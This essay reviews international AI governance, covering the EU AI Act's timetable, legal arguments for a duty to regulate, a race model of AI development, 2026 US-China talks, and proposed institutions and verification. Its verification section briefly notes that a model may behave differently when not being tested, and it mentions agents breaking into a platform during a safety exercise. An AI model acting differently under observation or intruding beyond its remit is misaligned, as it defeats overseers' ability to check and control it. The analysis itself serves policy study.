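The Basel case also shows that a common rule can lead many countries to make the same mistake. Acharya and colleagues concluded that successful arbitrage concentrated risk, because many banks depended on short-term lenders who could all withdraw at once. If countries had chosen more varied rules, they would probably have made more varied mistakes. But variety is less useful against a catastrophic technology, because one country's mistake could harm everyone.

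### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets detailed common rules for AI across 27 countries. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, places strict requirements on high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, and places few or none on most other systems. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

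In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a guide for businesses, gives the new timetable.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, including social scoring | February 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training content for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
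| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 |
| Telling users when they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | August 2026, with marking for older systems from December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure | December 2027 |
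| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2028 |

The EU postponed its rules for uses such as recruitment and credit, originally due in August 2026, because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The delay has a lasting effect because most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

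These countries had already agreed on the purpose of the law. The delay came from turning that purpose into tests an engineer could apply and finding people to enforce them. A simple ban was much faster. The new prohibition on sexual images came in with the Omnibus in July and, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports, was in force by 2 December, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

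The Act addresses catastrophic risk mainly through its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the postponed rules have little to do with it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit that MIRI's draft treaty would set on training. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

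Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, object that the EU AI Act does not directly confront the danger of human extinction. This criticism fits the Act's high-risk rules better than its rules for general-purpose models. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for those models agree to assess risks that include loss of human control, although signing is voluntary.

The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as the journalist Alina Maria Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to her earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

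*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an early test of enforcement. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In an open letter, several civil society groups and researchers warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check how much computing power a developer used and whether its test results are accurate. Without such checks, a developer could comply only on paper, as the banks did.

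### How far the EU rules have spread

The EU AI Act applies to companies outside Europe, even if their governments disagree with it. Habertürk's *AB Yapay Zeka Yasası'nda yeni yasaklar 2 Aralık'ta başlıyor* (2026), a Turkish news report, explains that a Turkish start-up has to follow the Act if it sells AI in the EU or if people there use its system's output. This is not yet a Brussels effect, because the company could still treat customers elsewhere differently.

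A frontier developer has a good reason to follow one set of rules everywhere, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. But it could add safeguards for European users only, or release its models later in Europe. Apple and Meta both withheld some AI products from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about other European laws. The EU would also have less influence over a dangerous model that a foreign company or army kept for its own use.

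Few governments have followed the EU closely. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 that, like the EU's, places heavier duties on "high-impact" uses of AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI the same year. Druzin and colleagues note, however, that the drafters deliberately kept its principles very general. In the United States, California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models in 2024, and the Trump administration later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI standards.

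The federal government was still rejecting global AI rules in November 2026. Uuk reports that the Commission hopes the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections will make an agreement easier, and that it is raising the subject at the G7, the G20 and the UN.

### Why common rules can work without common values

Harmonisation has a better record than the Basel accord's history suggests. Countries that distrust each other can accept each other's aircraft because their crews and engineers follow the same international standards. A review of 224 studies of treaties found that only agreements on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The Basel accord itself spread among governments with very different politics.

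These rules work because each country benefits from following them as long as the others do. An airline that ignored the standards would lose its landing rights. Limits on a dangerous technology are harder to sustain, because a country may gain most by breaking them while everyone else complies. Someone has to penalise violations, for example by denying access to a large market. A company will follow a safety rule, whatever its government's values, if losing the market would cost it more than the safety tests. This threat doesn't work against a secret military project, which has no customers.

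Common rules might also produce shared expectations later. Supervisors who use the same ratio have to compare results and explain exceptions to each other, which gives them practice in agreeing on what counts as safe. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee already had members, methods and a text to revise, and by the end of 2010 it had agreed on much stricter rules for capital and new ones for short-term borrowing. The Committee could do this without first agreeing on values, but it took a disaster to prompt it, as with the institutions Chesterman describes.

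The EU's Digital Services Act is consistent with either view. INSEAD Knowledge argues that all EU countries accepted the law because its goals, such as protecting people from illegal content, were not specific to any country. But those countries had been writing common rules for decades, and that experience may have made the goals easier to agree on.

### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

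Druzin and colleagues propose basing common rules on international law, which they argue already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. If they are right, governments would not need to agree on new values first, because the obligation would follow from principles they have already accepted.

The argument begins with the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Later treaties applied similar reasoning to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the principle now extends beyond the environment and covers threats to human existence.

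They combine this with the right to life. International law forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people from others. A government would therefore have to regulate private AI developers as well as its own projects. Since the danger crosses borders, governments would have to cooperate too. In a 2001 dispute between Ireland and Britain about a nuclear fuel plant, an international tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks.

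Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the law are unsettled. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars apply it only to the environment. The strictest interpretation would require developers to prove that a system was safe before selling it. But the International Court of Justice held in a 2010 case about pulp mills that precaution did not automatically shift the burden of proof.

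Enforcement would be difficult even if the courts accepted the argument. China has never ratified the main international treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States does not let individuals bring complaints under it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life binds every state through customary law, but customary law does not give anyone a court in which to sue either government.

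A weaker interpretation, that precaution permits states to restrict a technology but does not require them to, may be more useful. A country that banned a risky AI product might face a complaint that it was obstructing trade. In a dispute about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a respected source. Cautious countries could use this reasoning to defend their rules without waiting for experts to agree. On either interpretation, governments would still have to negotiate what the rules should contain.

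### The case against a global regulator

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) calls a global AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He wrote the study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets and limited government.

Thierer thinks an international treaty to control AI is unlikely to work because states refuse to sign treaties that limit their military power, or sign them and cheat. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning landmines. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. He argues that AI would be even harder to control because researchers can work at home on ordinary computers and code has no physical form to inspect.

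He thinks it unwise because a regulator would have to watch scientists all over the world to detect every dangerous project. That much surveillance could lead to global tyranny, which would itself be a catastrophe. It could also discourage research that makes people safer, since the same science often has good and bad uses. Thierer adds that countries that gave up AI weapons might be unable to defend themselves against countries that did not.

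He would rely instead on constant communication between governments, agreements among small groups of countries, and "soft law" (informal norms and professional standards). He accepts some precaution, and agrees that autonomous weapons may need some binding limits.

The surveillance objection is strongest against a plan to monitor every laboratory and weaker against rules for the few companies that build frontier AI. Soft law avoids the danger of tyranny, but it leaves a developer free to ignore norms when a rival is about to overtake it.

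The biological weapons example is a problem for Evgeniou and Van der Heyden as well as for supporters of common rules. The convention's members had formally agreed on a goal as well as a rule, but they had no inspectors to check whether the Soviet Union complied.

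## How agreement on goals and values is meant to work

The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and went on making them, so a government's signature is weak evidence that it shares a treaty's goal. Evgeniou and Van der Heyden could reply that the Soviet leaders never held the goal, and that governments should find out what they really agree on before they write rules. Whether this is practical depends on what governments would have to agree on, because people use "shared values" to mean quite different things.

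Agreement on goals and values may mean shared moral beliefs, such as how far a state may limit people's freedom to keep order. It may instead mean a common goal, such as preventing an AI system that nobody can switch off, or a common vocabulary for danger, so that officials in two countries mean the same thing by "serious incident" and can tell when one has happened.

Countries or companies can share goals without sharing values, or the reverse. American and Soviet leaders disagreed about most moral questions in politics, but they negotiated limits on their weapons because both wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Two companies run by people with the same religion and politics can still race each other to release a new product.

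Shared moral beliefs, common goals and a common vocabulary also differ in how hard they are to achieve. Moral beliefs change over generations, and no negotiator can promise to change them. Leaders can announce a common goal quickly, but outsiders then have to guess whether they mean it. A common vocabulary takes technical staff some time to write, and it commits nobody to anything. The INSEAD essay does not distinguish goals from values, and its plan is far more realistic if a common goal is enough.

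### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy can remain stable when its citizens follow conflicting religions and philosophies. He thought they could reach an "overlapping consensus", in which everyone accepts the same basic principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. For example, a Catholic might support religious freedom because she believes forced faith is worthless, while an atheist might support it because he believes the state should not tell people what to believe.

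Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Someone who supports religious freedom on principle will still support it when her own church becomes the majority, but a party to a truce may not. The INSEAD essay raises the concern that states will drop common rules once they are powerful. To prevent that, governments would need something close to an overlapping consensus, but rivals who fear each other are more likely to manage a truce.

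The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the incompletely theorised agreement, which is less demanding because people may agree only on a result, without the shared principles that Rawls's citizens have. Suppose three judges agree that a dismissed worker should win her case, one out of fairness to her, another because of how other employers will behave, and the third because of an earlier ruling. They can decide the case without settling which of them has the right theory.

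Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's idea in AI policy. They think it suits situations where people share an urgent practical problem but cannot soon resolve their underlying disagreement. They credit such agreements with making possible the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which UN members adopted in 1948 despite very different ideas of where rights come from.

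Stix and Maas had researchers in mind rather than governments. Some AI policy researchers work on existing problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, while others worry about future systems that could endanger civilisation. Policymakers who see the two groups arguing may treat them as interest groups and ignore both. Stix and Maas think this happened to nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between two prominent scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left a distorted picture of the field. They contrast that dispute with the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists set common standards for recombinant DNA.

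They suggest several policies that both camps could support. One is a norm of caution about publishing research that others could misuse. Researchers concerned with the present would support it because criminals and propagandists might use the research, and those concerned with the future because it could discourage the open development of very advanced AI. Both might also want limits on AI that manipulates people, the first camp to protect citizens' independence now and the second to make it harder for a future government to fix its own values in place permanently. Activists and lawyers from both camps have already worked together on military AI.

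Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind may be brittle, because the parties have not discussed their reasons and so can't tell which change of circumstances will end it. For example, two governments might ban AI systems that attack computer networks autonomously, one because it fears accidents and the other because its rival's systems are better. The ban could collapse as soon as the second government catches up. Both authors also note that an early agreement may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy.

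The most important weakness here is vagueness. Parties may agree on a phrase such as "developers should ensure responsible AI development" instead of something specific, such as a certificate that requires named safety tests. Stix and Maas object that vague wording discourages open debate about principles and still gives nobody anything definite to do. The Statement on Superintelligence partly avoids this problem because it calls for a ban, which is a definite demand, but its conditions for lifting the ban are vague.

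Governments also have more to lose from compromise than researchers, who risk a little influence by compromising with the other camp. A government that slows down to accommodate a rival may fall permanently behind it.

### Why rivals who fear disaster may still race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Every team values the possible outcomes in the same way:

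- It wins and its AI is safe: 1
- A rival wins and the rival's AI is safe: 1 − *e*
- The winner's AI causes a disaster: 0

Enmity (*e*) ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that a team is behind and can win only by cutting its safety level to *s*, which is the probability that its AI will turn out safe. If it cuts corners, it can expect *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0, which is simply *s*. If it holds back, the rival wins safely and the team gets 1 − *e*. It therefore gains by cutting corners whenever

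*s* > 1 − *e*.

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so the team will accept a risk of up to *e*. When *e* is 0.1, losing to the rival is worth 0.9, and the team will accept a risk only if it is below 10 per cent. When *e* is 0.9, losing is worth only 0.1, and the team will accept any risk below 90 per cent.

In both cases, the teams agree that a disaster is the worst thing that could happen, but sharing the goal of avoiding one doesn't stop them. The difference between the cases comes from how much the teams mind losing.

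This simplified calculation assumes that the rival will certainly win if the team holds back, and that the rival's AI is perfectly safe. If the rival is careless too, holding back is worth less. Say *e* is 0.1 and the rival's AI has only an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Letting the rival win is then worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so the team will accept a risk of up to 28 per cent instead of 10. The rival can reason the same way, so each team's carelessness gives the other a reason to be more careless.

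In the full model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins. A large *μ* means capability matters more than risk-taking. The teams adjust to each other until none can do better by changing its own level of safety (a Nash equilibrium).

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk that the runner-up would gain nothing by trying to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues show that a leader with a lead of *Δ* and an enmity of *e* chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e* or 1, whichever is lower. With a lead of 0.2, a leader whose enmity is 0.1 can be completely safe. If its enmity is 0.9, there is only a 22 per cent chance that the AI is safe.

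Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams when *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 10% | 30% |
| Every team's capability | 5% | 38% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Once each team knows its own capability, learning about its rivals' halves the danger in this example if the teams hardly mind losing to each other, but increases it if they are bitter rivals. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so a disaster is likely only when every team is weak. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, however capable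 they both are.

Hostile countries can still have reason to share some information, but in the model the danger rises when teams learn how capable their rivals are. Two governments could compare methods for testing an AI system without revealing how well their own systems performed, although in practice sharing the methods may reveal the results. The model also leaves out safety agreements that the teams could check. Armstrong and colleagues note that friendlier teams might reach such an agreement, and that secrecy would make the necessary trust harder to build.

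The suggested ways to reduce enmity are building trust, sharing technology or discoveries, merging projects, and agreeing on common aims. Only the last sounds like the INSEAD plan, and none of them requires shared moral beliefs. Two companies with identical morals will still fight hard for a market if the winner takes everything. Enmity could be low even between governments that disapprove of each other, if each expected the winner to share the benefits and leave the loser alone. Moral differences matter when they make one side expect the other to dominate it, and Washington and Beijing may well see each other this way.

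Nobody can measure *e* for a real government, so the percentages are only illustrations, but the argument behind them is fairly robust. A rival's promise to share the benefits of winning, if credible, might reduce the danger more than a joint declaration that disasters are bad.

### Whether written principles change behaviour

By 2019, organisations had published many declarations about AI, both jointly and individually. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines to see whether the world was converging on shared principles. Private companies had written 19 of them and government agencies 18, and 88 per cent came out after 2016. The researchers grouped their contents into eleven principles.

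| Principle | Documents, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (not causing harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. The documents differed, however, in what they meant by these principles. Of the 73 that favoured transparency, some called for developers to publish their source code. Others called for them to explain how they used data, what their systems could not do or who was responsible for them. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly preferred technical solutions. This is nearly the reverse of an incompletely theorised agreement, because the writers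 agreed on a word but not on what to do.

The eleven principles did not include preventing a catastrophe. Jobin and colleagues counted safety, security and precaution under non-maleficence, which also covered much milder harms. Their collection is also poor evidence of which values rival powers share, because more than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, none came from China, and Africa and South America were represented only through international organisations.

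Vague principles might still be useful if reading them made people behave better. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a computing professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as its lead developer.

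The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups of about equal size. They told one group that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other that it was based on the association's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to the same 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. In one dilemma, a developer who had to finish some work could either copy the data onto a personal drive and take it home or stay late at the office.

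The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. The result for students was the same when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the page describing the code.

Knowing about a real scandal may have had more influence. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software in diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none had been willing to write such software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways that affect their ethics.

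The experiment is a rather weak test of whether shared values change behaviour. Even the participants who never saw the code had heard that the company cared about ethics. Nobody stood to gain or lose by their answers, and a small effect could easily go unnoticed in groups of this size. Reading a code once is also very different from spending years among colleagues who believe in it. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect.

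Still, there is little support here for the idea that a common text will change conduct by itself. Almost all the participants already thought ethical behaviour was important for success in an organisation.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China began with narrow arrangements for handling accidents rather than trying to agree on values first. They left most of their differences alone.

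Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a three-day summit in Washington in September. Afterwards, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it. The two governments had not yet agreed on what counted as an AI accident.

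The definition will matter more than the name. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first have to make its own big AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Earlier in the year, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

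None of this would require either government to change its views on democracy or free markets. They could define a serious incident the same way and still subsidise rival chipmakers. But shared definitions would not be enough to make the channel work, because a government that reports an accident also reveals something about what its systems can do. Triolo thought that whether the channel survived a crisis would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

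The next meeting took place in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Beforehand, on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

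Those differences were obvious on 19 November, when Trump told the APEC leaders that his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control. In July, he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

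A day later, Bessent told CNBC about an agreement that went further. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the trip's major achievements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the agreement in writing after the talks. The Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems.

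According to the same article, Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. The new understanding covers many more operations, but its requirements are much less clear. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

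On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because it "may be too super", but he gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China to win. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails. He may have changed his mind, or he may accept an arrangement between two leaders while still rejecting one that includes everyone else.

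Both governments endorse human control as a goal, but so far it is the sort of vague principle that Stix and Maas warned about. It also has not made the two sides noticeably less hostile, so enmity, in the race model's terms, has remained high. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres.

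These talks count against the claim that governments must share values before they can agree on anything, because Washington and Beijing set up an incident channel without discussing the deeper questions. Evgeniou and Van der Heyden could answer that the results are limited because the two sides share so little. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that even September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could allow. It is too early to tell who is right. A good test would be an accident that embarrasses the country where it happens, because its government would have a reason not to use the channel.

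The talks also show that governments disagree internally, a difficulty that the INSEAD essay overlooks. The American and Chinese militaries have been negotiating a separate memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that progress had been slow amid differing views within the US administration. On chips, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales to China while Bessent has been more hawkish. A plan for America and China to agree on their goals assumes that each has a settled set of goals. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

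### Whether survival needs shared values

Supporters of a ban think the search for common values is a distraction. They make this case in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Aligned to whom?* refers to the common question of which humans' values an aligned superintelligence should follow.

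They reply that nobody can yet give an AI any particular set of goals, so for now it doesn't matter which goals would be best. People disagree about religion, politics and morality, but hardly anyone wants all life on Earth to end. Governments could therefore ban superintelligence without agreeing on what it should do, or even on whether anyone should ever build it.

On this view, discussing values too early is harmful as well as unnecessary. Leaders who ask what a superintelligence should be used for start to see it as a prize, which encourages them to race for it. Its proponents advise governments to decide first whether to rush ahead, and to leave the uses of a safe superintelligence until somebody knows how to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares have their own proposal for those uses, coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would aim at what all living people would want if they knew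 more and were more like the people they wished to be. But they refuse to make it part of the case for a ban: "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity."

A strong objection to the INSEAD plan is that every value negotiators add to an agreement gives some government another reason to refuse it. A treaty that protects privacy and democracy as well as human survival would be harder for China to sign, and no better at preventing extinction.

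But the race model shows that wanting to survive is not enough, because all the teams want to avoid a disaster and still take risks to beat each other. Supporters of a ban also need governments to believe that nobody can win. The model has no option of not building the AI, but one can be added. Suppose that a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each government and winning safely is worth 1. A government that sees only a 5 per cent chance of building superintelligence safely would expect 0.05 from breaking the ban, so it has no reason to cheat while its rivals comply, however much it dislikes them. A government that puts the chance at 80 per cent would expect 0.8 from breaking the ban, and would be tempted to break it.

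The disagreement is then more about facts than values, and AI researchers disagreed widely about those facts in the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite. A government that put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent would expect a payoff of 0.9 from building a superintelligence, well above 0.5, so fear of disaster alone would not keep it in the agreement. It would also need to expect that others would detect and punish a violation.

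If American and Chinese experts ran the same tests and described the results in the same terms, their estimates of the risk might move closer together, which no declaration of values would achieve. The experts could also converge on the wrong answer, or find the tests reassuring. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good". A president who believes that can want humanity to survive as much as anyone at MIRI does and still see no reason for a ban.

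## Institutions that turn agreement into conduct

American and Chinese experts can run the same tests only if somebody writes the tests, gets access to the AI systems and decides what happens when a system fails. Governments first need an account of the danger, then standards for how developers should handle it. They have to check that developers comply, hear about accidents in time and respond when someone breaks the rules. They may also have to share the technology's benefits, because a country that gets nothing from an agreement has little reason to stay in it.

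### Four models for an international institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) grouped these jobs into four possible institutions. The team came from universities and two leading developers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Model | What it would do | Existing bodies like it | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts together to assess benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
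| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering | Technology changes faster than standards; countries may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous technology |
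| AI Safety Project | Run large-scale shared research on making AI safe | CERN; the ITER fusion project | Companies may withhold their models or lose safety staff to it |

Ho and colleagues leave open whether governments should create new bodies or expand existing ones. They also expect some of the jobs to be combined in one body. A safety project, for example, could summarise other people's research for governments as well as doing its own.

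None of the four is quite the new body for aligning goals and values that Evgeniou and Van der Heyden call for in INSEAD Knowledge. The commission comes closest, but its members would try to agree on facts, and Ho and colleagues suggest that, like the IPCC, it inform policy without prescribing it. The governance organisation would start with members who already agree on enough to write a standard, which is the agreement the INSEAD plan is meant to produce. A body for aligning values would produce nothing comparable to a standard, so it would be hard to tell whether it was working.

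The newspaper version of the essay leaves some room for compromise, because in it Evgeniou and Van der Heyden want governments to discuss goals before they call for harmonisation, "or at least simultaneously". If both happened at once, engineers could write common tests while diplomats were still debating what the tests were for.

Whether the UN should house such a body is a separate dispute. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that AI raises too many different issues for one agency, and that the UN's members are too divided in their political values to run it well. It recommends AI programmes inside existing UN agencies instead. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting,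 and help governments train regulators, but would not license every model. An agency with such limited powers could probably survive disagreements about values, but it would have no power to block a developer's actions.

### Assessing the science

A scientific body combines research, test results and expert judgement into an account of the danger that all governments can use. The IPCC's assessment drew on 14,000 papers and involved 234 scientists from 66 countries. Government representatives approve its key documents line by line, but any changes must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. Governments that have approved the text will find it awkward to reject its conclusions later.

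This works less well for AI. When Ho and colleagues wrote, there was little research on the risks of advanced systems, and experts disagreed about whether extinction was a serious possibility. If governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there is no mature science to limit the influence of their political interests. Choosing members from around the world makes the results more legitimate but may make agreement on definite conclusions harder.

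In August 2025 the UN General Assembly settled the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Separating the scientists from the diplomats is sensible because it gives the scientists some protection from pressure. But the panel has to rely on existing evidence, and much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them.

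### Setting standards

To turn a description of a danger into a requirement that a developer can pass or fail, a standards body has to choose a test, a score that counts as dangerous and a safeguard that the developer must add if its model reaches that score. For example, a standard based on the goal that "models should not help terrorists" would specify the tasks on which testers try to get help, how long they try and how much help is too much.

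International standards usually take years to write, but Ho and colleagues point out that last year's frontier models are already outdated and widely available. A small group of countries can move faster than a large one but may then struggle to recruit countries that had no part in writing the rules. The standards body also has to decide which systems to exempt, because billions of people use AI and a standard covering all of it would be unmanageable.

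National AI safety institutes do much of the technical work. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published a report summarising its research on more than 30 frontier systems. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has started work on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Institutes from several countries have formed a network, held joint tests and, in February 2026, published areas of agreement on how to run automated evaluations.

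Joint testing is useful because the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the tasks the testers choose. The World Internet Conference recommends that testers also report separately what a model can do without its safeguards and how much risk remains with them in place. A government worried about model theft needs the first result, since a thief may be able to remove the safeguards, while one worried about ordinary customers needs the second.

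### What inspectors can and cannot see

Verification depends on finding something that an outsider can observe and a cheat cannot easily hide. For frontier AI there are five main candidates:

- **Computing hardware.** A few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can compare sales records with the chips they find in data centres.
- **Energy use.** An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. A project with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes.
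- **Facilities.** Large data centres need buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit.
- **Audits.** An auditor can read a developer's records, interview its engineers and repeat its safety tests.
- **Staff reports.** Employees may know about a secret project or a falsified test, and may report it if the law protects them.

The first three work best for very large projects. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s, but 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. That wouldn't stand out in satellite images or power company records, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informers.

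Even at a declared site, counting chips doesn't show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better training methods are even harder to detect, because a researcher can memorise them. A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy while leaving the original in place. Testers can observe how a model behaves but may not learn how it would behave when nobody is testing it. Hardware also becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time, as better methods let smaller projects achieve the same results.

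International bodies already check compliance in more and less intrusive ways. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments report on themselves. The aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies examine whether each country has adequate rules and sometimes whether it enforces them. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites. More intrusive checks catch more cheating but are harder to negotiate, because governments fear that inspectors will learn their secrets. Negotiators agreed, with difficulty, on inspections for chemical weapons but failed to agree on them for biological weapons.

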